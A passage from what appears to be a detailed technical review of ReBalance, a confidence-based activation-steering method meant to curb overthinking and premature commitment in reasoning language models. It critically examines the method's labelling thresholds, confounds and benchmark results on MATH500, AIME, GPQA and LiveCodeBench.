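$$\mathcal{O} = \{s : c_s \le \tau_c^L \text{ and } v_s \ge \tau_v^H\} \qquad \mathcal{U} = \{s : c_s \ge \tau_c^H \text{ and } v_s \le \tau_v^L\}$$

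Steps in $\mathcal{O}$ count as overthinking, steps in $\mathcal{U}$ as underthinking, and all others as normal. The thresholds $\tau^L$ and $\tau^H$ are the lower and upper quartiles of the model's own steps on 500 problems from MATH, the collection that MATH500 comes from. ReBalance uses a window of two steps, so the variance is $(c_s - c_{s-1})^2/4$ and the variance thresholds can be restated as changes in confidence:

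| Model | Overthinking: confidence at most | Overthinking: change at least | Underthinking: confidence at least | Underthinking: change at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.668 | 0.21 | 0.939 | 0.04 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.706 | 0.17 | 0.920 | 0.04 |

In the earlier counting example, the model's confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.70 when it dropped a good idea. That step counts as overthinking under QwQ's thresholds but as normal under the 1.5-billion-parameter model's, where 0.70 is not low enough. The final step, where confidence held steady at 0.97, counts as underthinking under both.

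Because the labels use quartiles, a quarter of a model's steps always have "low" confidence, even if the model never overthinks. The share of flagged steps therefore can't show whether one model overthinks more than another.

The rule can also contradict the definition. For example, the model that finds 17 + 25 = 42 and then checks the sum twice more is overthinking, because the checks come after $s^\star$. But simple arithmetic is easy to predict, and under the rule, two checks with a confidence of 0.98 would count as underthinking.

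Li and colleagues also tried labels based on the correct answer with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. They used another language model to find the first step that contained the answer, then labelled everything before that step underthinking and everything after it overthinking. The answer first appeared in the opening tenth of the chain in 27% of cases and in the final tenth in 16%, with fewer cases in each tenth between. They interpret the early peak as a sign of overthinking and the late peak as a sign of underthinking, but an answer may also appear late because the problem needed the whole chain.

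The average hidden states of the two groups were 11.4 units apart with these labels and 62.4 apart with the confidence labels. Li and colleagues take the larger distance as a sign of a clearer boundary between the two failures. But they found that a linear formula can estimate stepwise confidence from hidden states. Choosing steps from opposite ends of the confidence scale would therefore separate the hidden states even if confidence were unrelated to either failure. The confidence labels also worked better for steering, but that doesn't show that they identify the failures correctly.

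### Labelling responses with a shortening method

To check the rule, Li and colleagues needed examples of both failures. They ran each model normally and again with a method for reducing overthinking, then compared the two responses to each question:

| Normal run | Shortened run | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right, with less text | The normal run was overthinking |
| Right | Wrong | The shortened run was underthinking |

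These labels are correct only if the shortening method caused the difference, but the researchers sampled responses at a temperature of 0.7, so two runs can differ by chance. If a model has a 60% chance of solving a problem, the first of two ordinary runs will be right and the second wrong 24% of the time. When both are right, the second will be shorter about half the time. Guan and colleagues found large differences between chains for the same question, so this is a practical concern.

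The labels also leave out questions that the model gets wrong in the normal run, including every case in which it commits to a wrong idea on its own. All the examples of underthinking come from runs that the researchers shortened, and these runs may not resemble premature commitment in normal use.

### Confidence in each reasoning mode

The next table compares each failure with the "normal" response to the same questions. Confidence is multiplied by 100 and variance by 1,000.

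| Model | Failure | Confidence, normal → failure | Variance, normal → failure | Length, normal → failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Overthinking | 80.4 → 78.6 | 18.5 → 21.3 | 1,357 → 2,386 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Underthinking | 85.1 → 89.7 | 22.2 → 16.7 | 2,909 → 1,726 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Overthinking | 90.0 → 81.8 | 11.0 → 23.0 | 2,809 → 5,995 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Underthinking | 82.4 → 91.2 | 22.0 → 12.0 | 3,259 → 2,752 |
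| Qwen3-14B | Overthinking | 92.6 → 88.1 | 8.7 → 12.1 | 5,763 → 8,819 |
| Qwen3-14B | Underthinking | 85.3 → 92.7 | 11.3 → 8.0 | 6,305 → 5,743 |
| QwQ-32B | Overthinking | 84.0 → 75.4 | 16.1 → 22.1 | 3,712 → 6,377 |
| QwQ-32B | Underthinking | 76.2 → 78.9 | 18.5 → 17.6 | 4,573 → 3,080 |

Two of these values are corrections of apparent misprints. Li and colleagues print 9.27 for the confidence of Qwen3-14B's underthinking responses and 1.76 for the variance of QwQ's, and both decimal points seem to be one place too far to the left. A confidence of 9.27 would contradict their conclusion, and a variance of 1.76 would greatly exaggerate the fall in QwQ's variance.

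With these corrections, the expected pattern appears in all eight comparisons. Overthinking responses have lower confidence and higher variance than their partners, while underthinking responses have higher confidence and lower variance. The differences in confidence range from 1.8 to 8.8 points.

Some of the averages may come from very few responses, and the table gives no margins of error. QwQ gets only 31 MATH500 problems wrong with NoWait, a shortening method that bans words such as "wait". If the researchers used NoWait and one run per question, QwQ's underthinking group had at most 31 responses.

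The pattern does not hold when responses from different comparisons are mixed, as they would be in practice. In the 7-billion-parameter model, normal responses in the overthinking comparison (confidence 90.0, variance 11.0) have almost the same averages as underthinking ones (91.2 and 12.0). Normal responses in the underthinking comparison (82.4 and 22.0) have almost the same averages as overthinking ones (81.8 and 23.0). A controller processes one response at a time, without a matching normal response for comparison, so it could not use these averages to identify which responses need correcting.

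### Difficulty or the shortening method

Question difficulty could produce this overlap, because questions that a model still gets right after shortening are probably easier than those it gets wrong. Suppose normal confidence is 90 on easy questions and 82 on hard ones, and that overthinking lowers confidence by 8 points while premature commitment raises it by 8. Overthinking an easy question would then bring confidence down to 82, the normal level for a hard one, and committing too early on a hard question would bring it up to 90, the normal level for an easy one. Confidence would respond to both failures, but no single threshold could detect them unless the question's difficulty were known.

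This doesn't fit the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its normal confidence was higher in the underthinking comparison (85.1) than in the overthinking comparison (80.4), even though the underthinking questions should be harder.

The shortening method itself is another possible cause. The labels imply that the "normal" partner of an overthinking response is the shortened run, and that the "normal" partner of an underthinking response is the unshortened run. The lengths in the table fit this. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model can therefore be rearranged:

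| Run | Questions right in both runs | Questions wrong after shortening |
|---|---|---|
| Normal run | Confidence 81.8, variance 23.0 | Confidence 82.4, variance 22.0 |
| Shortened run | Confidence 90.0, variance 11.0 | Confidence 91.2, variance 12.0 |

Shortening raised confidence by about 8 or 9 points and roughly halved the variance, whether the answer stayed right or became wrong. Li and colleagues found that NoWait and SEAL, a method that steers the model away from reflection and changes of approach, raise confidence throughout the reasoning. In all eight comparisons, the shortened run has higher confidence and lower variance, so the effect of shortening could explain the direction of every difference even if confidence had no connection with either failure.

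A fairer test of underthinking would compare shortened runs that went wrong with shortened runs that stayed right. In the published averages, the wrong runs were more confident by 9.3 points in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 1.2 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.1 in Qwen3-14B, but less confident by 5.1 points in QwQ. The groups still differ in difficulty, so the comparison doesn't disprove a connection between confidence and underthinking, but it doesn't consistently support one either.

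### Longer responses and persistent confidence

Li and colleagues also measured how confidence varies with response length on the 500 problems of MATH500. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how similarly two quantities rank the same responses. The last column of the table gives the share of neighbouring pairs of steps in which both steps are above, or both below, the model's median confidence.

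| Model | Length and lowest step confidence | Length and confidence variance | Neighbouring steps on the same side |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.73 | 0.60 | 66.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −0.62 | 0.46 | 65.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.68 | 0.62 | 65.8% |
| QwQ-32B | −0.80 | 0.70 | 67.2% |

Longer responses had lower minimum confidence and higher variance in every model. But longer responses have more steps, so they are more likely to contain a very uncertain one. If each step independently had a 5% chance of falling below 0.5, a 10-step response would have a 40% chance of containing such a step, and a 100-step response would have a 99% chance. Length could therefore correlate strongly with minimum confidence even without any overthinking.

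Variance is less vulnerable to this effect, but Li and colleagues calculated it over the whole response for this correlation, while ReBalance uses the variance of the last two steps. The correlation therefore doesn't directly test ReBalance's signal. Problem difficulty could also explain both correlations, since harder problems tend to produce longer and less certain reasoning.

The result can also depend strongly on how a measure combines tokens. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on translation, mathematics and summarization. As outputs got longer, the probability of the whole sequence fell, which suggests more uncertainty, but average token entropy also fell, which suggests less. *U-Space* (2026) kept the question and answer fixed and lengthened the reasoning with filler. Summed uncertainty rose because every extra token added to the total, while averaged scores moved towards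 the filler's own average.

*U-Space* also found that the median wrong response was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one across its four benchmarks. The two length distributions overlapped too much for them to identify individual errors.

Persistence matters because ReBalance looks back only one step. Neighbouring steps are on the same side of the median 65% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% if confidence varied at random, so confidence is somewhat stable. But a prediction based on the previous step would still be wrong about a third of the time, so Li and colleagues go too far in concluding that the previous step is enough to infer the current state accurately.

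Differences between questions could produce the same rate. Suppose that 79% of steps are above the median in half of the responses and 21% in the other half. Even if the steps within each response were independent, neighbouring steps would be on the same side of the median 67% of the time, and so would steps two apart. If each step instead depended only on the one before, the rate for steps two apart would fall to about 56%. Li and colleagues counted only neighbouring pairs, so their results can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

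### Hesitation and real difficulty

The evidence that low confidence accompanies hesitation is better. Li and colleagues averaged the 7-billion-parameter model's confidence over steps containing particular words. Steps with "maybe" averaged 0.674, "alternatively" 0.684 and "wait" 0.733, all below the overall mean of 0.816. Each word occurred more than 1,800 times.

Words that do not suggest hesitation can also occur in uncertain steps. "Summarizing" had an average confidence of only 0.500, perhaps because a summary can be phrased in several ways, though the word occurred just 14 times. Hesitation is also sometimes useful, as ARBOR found when it examined which branches the model abandoned.

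In *Think Less, Locally*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used ReBalance's overthinking rule to shorten the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They replaced the geometric mean with an ordinary average but kept the two-step window and the quartile thresholds. They think confidence alone can't reliably distinguish redundant reasoning from real difficulty, so they used a larger model, Qwen3-30B, to check whether the step after each flagged point only repeated earlier work.

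At each confirmed point, the original model wrote eight new continuations. The researchers then trained it to prefer the shortest correct one to its original text. To test whether the choice of points mattered, they trained another version with randomly chosen points from similar positions in the chains:

| Questions | Accuracy before training | Accuracy, random points | Accuracy, confirmed points |
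|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 90.3% | 89.7% | 91.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 50.8% | 50.0% | 54.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 37.9% | 35.8% | 40.4% |

Both versions cut response length by 42% to 45%, so the confirmed points gave better accuracy for about the same reduction. All three sets are small, and Yuan and colleagues averaged eight runs, so the advantage is uncertain. The advantage also reflects the confidence rule and the judge together, so the comparison doesn't show how well the rule chooses points by itself.

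### Model family, difficulty and temperature

Even if confidence varies with the two failures, it also varies with other things, including the model family. Li and colleagues found similar confidence distributions on MATH500 for QwQ-32B and the two R1-Distill-Qwen models, but a clearly different one for Qwen3-14B. In the table of reasoning modes, Qwen3-14B's overthinking responses have an average confidence of 88.1, higher than either group of normal responses from QwQ-32B. A threshold chosen for one model could therefore fail on the other.

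Difficulty is another influence. MATH problems have official difficulty levels from 1 to 5, which allows a comparison within one model and one type of question. The table gives quartiles of stepwise confidence, multiplied by 100, and the upper quartile of variance, multiplied by 1,000:

| Model and problems | Lower quartile, confidence | Upper quartile, confidence | Upper quartile, variance |
|---|---|---|---|
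| QwQ-32B, MATH level 1 | 74.8 | 92.8 | 5.2 |
| QwQ-32B, MATH level 3 | 71.0 | 92.1 | 6.9 |
| QwQ-32B, MATH level 5 | 69.2 | 91.1 | 7.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.9 | 94.4 | 6.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH | 66.8 | 93.9 | 11.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 58.9 | 90.2 | 9.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, GPQA | 56.5 | 82.8 | 9.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, StrategyQA (common sense) | 61.2 | 85.8 | 8.3 |

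QwQ had lower confidence and higher variance on harder MATH problems. Across datasets, difficulty only partly explains the differences. Li and colleagues class StrategyQA as simple, but the small model was less confident on it than on MATH. The small model's variance was lower on AIME 2025 than on MATH, although AIME is harder.

These differences matter because ReBalance sets its thresholds once for each model and uses them on every task. On GPQA, more than a quarter of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's steps fall below the low-confidence threshold from MATH, and fewer than a quarter rise above the high-confidence threshold. ReBalance may therefore treat steps on difficult science questions as overthinking more often, even though the model may most need to explore on those questions.

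Sampling temperature has the largest effect. Li and colleagues varied it for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, without steering:

| Temperature | Lower quartile, confidence | Upper quartile, confidence | Upper quartile, variance | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.0000 | 68.4% | 6,248 |
| 0.4 | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.0006 | 72.6% | 5,694 |
| 0.6 | 0.851 | 1.000 | 0.0039 | 79.4% | 4,584 |
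| 0.8 | 0.716 | 0.985 | 0.0098 | 81.0% | 4,529 |
| 1.0 | 0.552 | 0.945 | 0.0164 | 82.4% | 4,660 |

Much of this effect is purely mathematical. In the earlier four-token example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 raises the leading token's probability from 0.637 to 0.996.

At a temperature of 0.2, both confidence quartiles are 1 and both variance quartiles are 0. If ReBalance took its thresholds from these values, every step would meet the overthinking rule, because no confidence can exceed 1 and no variance can fall below 0. Most steps would also meet the underthinking rule. Li and colleagues avoided this by keeping the same thresholds at every temperature, but a low temperature then makes far more steps look like underthinking.

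They interpret the high confidence at low temperatures as premature commitment. The response lengths make this doubtful, because the model wrote the most tokens at temperature 0.2, where it was also the least accurate. A model that settles on an answer too soon should usually write less. Loops of repeated text would better explain why the long responses had high confidence, since repetition adds many tokens that are easy to predict, but the published averages don't show how often loops occurred.

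A threshold therefore applies only to the model, type of question and temperature used to set it. Calculating confidence from the raw scores at a fixed temperature of 1 would remove the sampling temperature's direct effect on the calculation, although that temperature would still change what the model writes. Adjusting for difficulty is harder because how difficult the model will find a new question is unknown when the controller runs.

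### No clear effect of model size

Comparing the four models does not isolate the effect of size, because they also differ in family and training. Only the two R1-Distill-Qwen models share a training method, and their results are mixed. The correlation between length and minimum confidence was weaker in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1.5-billion one, and neighbouring steps matched slightly less often. But the difference in confidence between overthinking responses and their partners was much larger in the 7-billion model, at 8.2 points compared with 1.8.

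QwQ-32B had the strongest correlations and the highest persistence, but its underthinking responses were only 2.7 points more confident than their partners, the smallest difference of the four models. In the comparison of shortened runs, the difference does fall as model size increases, from 9.3 points in the smallest model to −5.1 in the largest, but with four models from different families this could easily be a coincidence.

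Guan and colleagues' direct measurements also suggest that the kind of model can matter more than its size. GPT-OSS-20B had an Overthinking Ratio of 41.1%, far below all three R1-Distill-Qwen models, which differed little from one another. Li and colleagues did not include the 14- and 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill-Qwen models, and measuring stepwise confidence in them would better isolate the effect of size.

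Their abstract and the caption of an opening figure give the range of model sizes as 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, but every table of results and the list of tested models start at 1.5 billion. The steering vectors Li released in *ReBalance Steering Vectors* cover only the models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The published results therefore provide no evidence for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, or for models with more than 32 billion, including the strongest models of late 2026.

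## Steering reasoning by its confidence: how ReBalance works and what it achieved

Steering a model by its confidence could improve its answers, even though confidence may not reliably identify overthinking and premature commitment. ReBalance measures confidence after every step and adjusts the model's hidden state at the start of the next one. This pushes the model either to commit to its current path or to explore others. Unlike DEER, ReBalance never cuts the reasoning off. It needs no retraining.

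### Finding the steering vector

Li and colleagues prepare each model once, in four steps:

1. The model solves 500 problems from the MATH training set. A program records the confidence and variance of every step, and the hidden state at the step's first token.
2. The program labels the steps with the quartile thresholds from the previous section and ignores those that count as normal.
3. The program averages the hidden states in each group, which gives $\mu_O$ for overthinking and $\mu_U$ for underthinking.
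4. The difference between the averages, scaled to a length of 1, is the steering vector:

$$\mathbf{u} = \frac{\mu_O - \mu_U}{\lVert \mu_O - \mu_U \rVert}$$

The vector points from underthinking to overthinking, so adding it should encourage exploration and subtracting it should encourage commitment. Li and colleagues use the first token of each step because it often sets the step's direction, as "wait" or "alternatively" does, and every later token in the step can depend on it.

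To choose a layer, they compress each layer's hidden states to 64 numbers and fit a linear formula that estimates stepwise confidence from those numbers. They pick the layer where the formula explains the most variation in confidence, which is usually in the middle or later part of the model. The vectors Li released apply to layer 19 in the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, layer 22 in the 7-billion-parameter one and layer 58 in QwQ-32B.

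ReBalance uses confidence to assign the labels, choose the layer and, during use, set the size of each steering adjustment, so the vector may mostly separate uncertain text from predictable text.

### Deciding how hard to push

During generation, ReBalance adds $\alpha_s \mathbf{u}$ to the hidden state, where

$$\alpha_s = \text{sign}(c_s - \tau_c^H)\; B(c_s, v_s)\, \tanh\!\left(|c_s - \tau_c^H|\right)$$

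The push is negative, toward commitment, when confidence $c_s$ is below the upper threshold $\tau_c^H$, and positive, toward exploration, when it is above. The tanh function makes the push grow with the distance from the threshold. Its output is almost equal to its input for small numbers and never exceeds 1.

The amplitude $B$ depends on the label. It is close to $B_o$ for overthinking, $B_u$ for underthinking and $B_m$ for normal steps, and two gates blend these values so that the push doesn't jump at a threshold:

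$$B = B_m + (B_o - B_m)\,\psi_O + (B_u - B_m)\,\psi_U$$

$$\psi_O = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\tau_c^L - c_s}{\eta_c}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{v_s - \tau_v^H}{\eta_v}\right)$$

Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, and $\eta_c$ and $\eta_v$ set how gradual the transition is. If confidence and variance are both at their thresholds, each factor is 0.5 and the gate's value is 0.25. Well inside the overthinking region, its value is close to 1. The gate $\psi_U$ works the same way with the other two thresholds.

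The 1.5-billion-parameter model has confidence thresholds of 0.668 and 0.939 and variance thresholds of 0.0005 and 0.0110. Three pairs of steps show what the formula does:

| Confidence, previous step → latest step | Variance | Label | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 → 0.60 | 0.0225 | Overthinking | 0.33 × amplitude, towards commitment |
| 0.80 → 0.80 | 0 | Normal | 0.14 × amplitude, towards commitment |
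| 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.000025 | Underthinking | 0.03 × amplitude, towards exploration |

In the first row, confidence is 0.339 below the upper threshold, and tanh(0.339) is 0.33. In the last row, confidence is only 0.031 above that threshold. A step's confidence is known only when the step is complete, so the push has to act on the next step.

The middle row shows that ReBalance also steers normal steps. It can push in either direction, but because the sign changes at the upper quartile, it pushes towards commitment after about three-quarters of steps on problems like the 500 in the preparation set.

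### A very small push towards exploration

The formula also allows a much stronger push towards commitment than towards exploration. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so it can rise at most 0.061 above the threshold of 0.939, which limits the push towards exploration to 0.06 times the amplitude. The push towards commitment can in principle reach 0.73 times the amplitude.

The amplitudes $B_o$ and $B_u$ increase the imbalance. The steering vector has length 1, so the amplitudes are distances in hidden-state space. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the two group averages are 62.4 units apart. Li and colleagues set $B_o$ to the distance, measured along the vector, from the midpoint between the averages to the most extreme overthinking step. That distance must be at least half the gap between the averages, or 31.2 in this model. They set $B_u$ to a small fraction of the gap, because models are often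 highly confident during normal reasoning and a strong push would disturb it.

The default value of $B_u$ is 0.1, but Li and colleagues don't say whether this is a distance or a fraction of the gap between the averages, which is 62.4. If it is a distance, the push in the last row of the example is only 0.003. If it is a fraction, $B_u$ is about 6.2 and the push is about 0.19. Even then, the push towards commitment in the first row would be at least 10, more than 50 times as large.

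Li and colleagues varied $B_u$ in the same model. Their tests included OlympiadBench, a set of 675 difficult competition problems:

| $B_u$ | Accuracy, MATH500 | Tokens, MATH500 | Accuracy, OlympiadBench | Tokens, OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.0% | 3,343 | 39.4% | 7,147 |
| 0.1 (default) | 83.0% | 3,474 | 43.9% | 7,235 |
| 0.2 | 83.6% | 3,600 | 44.2% | 7,923 |
| 0.5 | 81.4% | 3,543 | 41.3% | 8,773 |
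| No steering | 79.6% | 4,516 | 41.2% | 8,785 |

The results suggest that $B_u$ is a fraction. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 added about 1,500 tokens on OlympiadBench and returned the model almost exactly to its unsteered accuracy and length. A change of a few hundredths of a unit would be unlikely to have that effect.

Removing the weak push towards exploration shortened responses by only 1%, but it lowered the OlympiadBench score by a surprising 4.5 points, or about 30 problems. A small push could have a large effect if it changed which word began a step, since everything after that word could then be different. But chance may account for part of the drop. The standard error of a single score on OlympiadBench's 675 problems is up to 1.9 points, and the scores on MATH500 and GSM8K fell by only 1.0 and 0.2 points. The table is some evidence that the push helps on hard problems, but repeated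 runs are needed to confirm this.

The procedure for setting the amplitude $B_m$ suggests that it is close to 31. If so, ReBalance would push a confident model less on a step it labels underthinking than on one it labels normal, even though its stated aim is to push harder as the model enters the overthinking or underthinking region.

### Results on mathematics problems

On MATH500, ReBalance shortened responses by about a fifth in all four models:

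| Model | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, ReBalance | Tokens, normal | Tokens, ReBalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 79.6% | 83.0% | 4,516 | 3,474 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 89.8% | 92.6% | 3,699 | 2,903 |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.8% | 94.0% | 4,470 | 3,641 |
| QwQ-32B | 94.8% | 95.2% | 4,535 | 3,662 |

Accuracy rose by about 3 points in the two small models. In the larger ones, it rose by just one and two problems out of 500, so we can safely conclude only that ReBalance saved tokens there without reducing accuracy. Averages over four runs, which Li and colleagues report for every model except QwQ, are almost the same.

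Single runs are much less informative on AIME, where a gain of 10 points means three more right answers. Li and colleagues also ran three of the models 16 times:

| Model | Questions | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, ReBalance | Tokens, normal | Tokens, ReBalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 19.6% | 35.6% | 12,931 | 9,179 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | AIME 2025 | 15.4% | 27.5% | 14,589 | 8,723 |
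| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | 41.3% | 57.9% | 13,764 | 9,167 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2025 | 27.3% | 40.0% | 12,192 | 9,241 |
| Qwen3-14B | AIME 2024 | 67.1% | 73.1% | 11,174 | 9,613 |
| Qwen3-14B | AIME 2025 | 54.4% | 57.3% | 12,457 | 11,013 |

Chance variation between runs could explain the 2.9-point gain in the last row, but not the gains of 12 to 17 points in the R1-Distill models. The QwQ results come from single runs only. QwQ's accuracy rose from 66.7% to 70.0% on AIME 2024, with responses 28% shorter, and from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, with responses 8% shorter.

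However, the R1-Distill models' scores without steering vary too much between tables to give a reliable estimate of how much ReBalance improves them. In the main table, ReBalance raises the 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 46.7% to 53.3%, a gain of two problems. In the single run reported beside the 16-run averages, it raises the score from 40.0% to 56.7%, a gain of five problems.

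Such differences remained even with repeated sampling. In a separate test with 20 responses per problem, the 1.5-billion-parameter model without steering averaged 10,645 tokens on AIME 2024, about 2,300 fewer than in the 16-run test. With ReBalance, the averages were close (9,243 and 9,179 tokens), so the saving was 13% in the 20-response test and 29% in the 16-run test. The unsteered averages cover hundreds of responses and should not differ this much by chance, so some condition of those runs probably changed. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference.

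### The limit of 16,000 tokens

Li and colleagues limited every response to 16,000 tokens, which is restrictive for AIME. Without steering, the smallest model averaged 14,589 tokens on AIME 2025. If the responses that finished averaged 8,000 tokens, about 82% of all responses must have hit the limit. A response that hits the limit before giving an answer counts as wrong, so a method can raise accuracy simply by making the model finish in time.

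Results from other studies suggest that the limit matters. In SmartSwitch's tests, the R1-Distill models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters solved 28.9% and 55.5% of the AIME 2024 problems without intervention. Against those baselines, ReBalance's gains of about 16 points shrink to 6.7 and 2.4 points. On AIME 2025, the gains shrink less, from 12.1 to 7.5 points for the smaller model and from 12.7 to 10 for the larger.

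Li and colleagues also tested FlashThink, an early exit method that uses a second model as a judge, with limits of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. QwQ's accuracy with FlashThink on AIME 2024 rose from 56.7% at the lower limit to 66.7% at the higher one. They report ReBalance's results only at 16,000 tokens. These results show that ReBalance helps when tokens are limited, which is common in practice, but not that it helps a model solve hard problems when it has enough tokens to finish.

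### Science, programming and rival methods

ReBalance keeps the vector and thresholds from the MATH problems when it moves to other subjects:

| Model | GPQA-Diamond, normal | GPQA-Diamond, ReBalance | LiveCodeBench, normal | LiveCodeBench, ReBalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17.1% (8,727 tokens) | 21.7% (6,902) | 19.5% (12,509) | 22.5% (11,622) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 33.8% (7,392) | 39.4% (5,180) | 44.0% (9,851) | 46.5% (8,651) |
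| Qwen3-14B | 60.6% (7,451) | 67.2% (5,779) | 83.5% (7,101) | 84.6% (6,088) |
| QwQ-32B | 63.1% (7,424) | 67.2% (6,296) | 87.5% (6,622) | 88.3% (5,649) |

Accuracy rose on GPQA, although the previous section gave a reason to expect trouble there: the smallest model is less confident on it, and more of its steps fall in the overthinking region. But the smallest model's scores are below the 25% that random guessing would give on four-option questions, so it must often have failed to produce a usable answer. It may have improved because it finished more responses, rather than because it got more of the science right.

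Most of these gains are too small to establish on their own. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions and this version of LiveCodeBench has 400, so the gains range from about 3 to 13 questions. Their consistency is more persuasive, because accuracy never fell in 36 comparisons across four models and nine sets of questions. If ReBalance had no effect on accuracy, about half of the single-run comparisons should have shown a loss.

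ReBalance usually had the highest accuracy among the methods Li and colleagues tested, though not the shortest responses. With the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH500, ReBalance was 92.6% accurate and used 2,903 tokens, while NoWait was 86.8% accurate and used 2,479. ReBalance's advantage was less clear with QwQ. NoWait and ReBalance were both 63.3% accurate on AIME 2025, but NoWait used 8,970 tokens to ReBalance's 11,575. DEER and ReBalance were both 70.0% accurate on AIME 2024, but DEER used 8,885 tokens to ReBalance's 10,350.

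Steering barely slows generation. The 7-billion-parameter model produced 78.5 tokens per second with ReBalance and 80.2 without it. Li and colleagues report that the average AIME 2024 response took 115 seconds instead of 175, a speedup of 1.5 times. That comparison uses the longer of the two sets of unsteered responses. With the response lengths in the main table, the same generation speeds would give 127 seconds instead of 149, a speedup of about 1.2 times.

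### Which parts of the method matter

A fixed push shows whether the vector changes behaviour as intended. On MATH500, Li and colleagues applied constant pushes of up to 3 units in either direction to the 7-billion-parameter model and QwQ. Pushing towards exploration raised accuracy and lengthened responses, by 147% in QwQ at the strongest setting. Pushing towards commitment saved tokens but reduced accuracy. A fixed push therefore trades accuracy against response length, so the benefit of ReBalance would have to come from varying the push.

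The next test removed parts of the control function in the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Version | Accuracy, MATH500 | Tokens, MATH500 | Accuracy, OlympiadBench | Tokens, OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ReBalance | 83.0% | 3,474 | 43.9% | 7,235 |
| Confidence alone | 82.6% | 3,387 | 41.7% | 6,612 |
| Variance alone | 76.6% | 3,596 | 39.6% | 6,876 |
| Window of 5 steps | 82.4% | 3,686 | 42.2% | 7,343 |
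| Window of 10 steps | 81.0% | 4,084 | 44.7% | 7,679 |

Confidence accounts for most of the benefit on MATH500, where the model solved only two more problems when variance was added. Steering by variance alone made the model less accurate than not steering it. That version holds confidence at its average, which is below the upper threshold, so it always pushes the model towards commitment. Its poor result may therefore be due more to this constant push than to a lack of information in the variance.

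Longer windows led to longer responses, perhaps because averaging over more steps hides brief drops in confidence. The smooth shape of the gates seems less important. When Li and colleagues tried four other shapes, accuracy on MATH500 stayed between 81.2% and 84.0% for the smallest model and between 91.2% and 92.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

The choice of preparation problems shifts the balance between accuracy and length. On MATH500, the smallest model reached 80.6% accuracy with 3,221 tokens when prepared on GSM8K's school problems, and 84.0% with 3,796 tokens when prepared on AIME 2025. Easy problems produce higher confidence thresholds, so more steps later count as overthinking. Common-sense questions from StrategyQA worked as well as MATH (83.4% and 3,667 tokens), so the vector does not depend on mathematical content.

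Li and colleagues also built a vector from labels based on the correct answer. It raised the smallest model's accuracy on MATH500 to 81.8% but slightly lengthened its responses, to 4,715 tokens. On AIME 2024, accuracy was 20.0%, compared with 36.7% for the confidence-based vector. This comparison supports confidence labels less strongly than it appears to, because the steering strength also changed. That strength depends on the gap between the group averages, which is much smaller with the answer-based labels, so the steering was probably several times weaker.

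### Changing the temperature instead

To test whether the idea depends on steering vectors, Li and colleagues kept the confidence signal but changed the sampling temperature. They set it to 1.2 when they detected underthinking and 0.7 when they detected overthinking. Since 0.7 was already the default, the main change was to add randomness after very confident steps. The results on OlympiadBench, the largest of the sets they used for this test, were:

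| Model | No intervention | Temperature | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.2% (8,785 tokens) | 44.7% (8,538) | 43.9% (7,235) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.1% (7,590) | 57.5% (7,498) | 57.0% (6,321) |
| QwQ-32B | 66.7% (8,219) | 67.6% (8,160) | 68.6% (7,422) |

Steering and changing the temperature resulted in about the same accuracy, but steering saved 10% to 18% of tokens, while changing the temperature saved no more than 3%. The steering vector seems to be responsible for most of the savings, though a simpler method can improve accuracy by a similar amount.

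A higher constant temperature alone may produce some of the gain. On MATH500, the smallest model was 82.4% accurate at a temperature of 1.0 without steering, close to ReBalance's 83.0% at the default of 0.7. Adding ReBalance at 1.0 left accuracy unchanged and cut the average response by a quarter, to 3,488 tokens. At a temperature of 0.2, it raised accuracy by 8.6 points, to 77.0%. Li and colleagues attribute this to less underthinking, but responses also became 31% shorter, which again suggests that ReBalance reduced loops of repeated text.

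None of the experiments tests pushes of the same sizes at randomly chosen steps. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from knowing when the model is confident and how much comes from a moderate, varying push that would work at any time.

### Does the model still explore?

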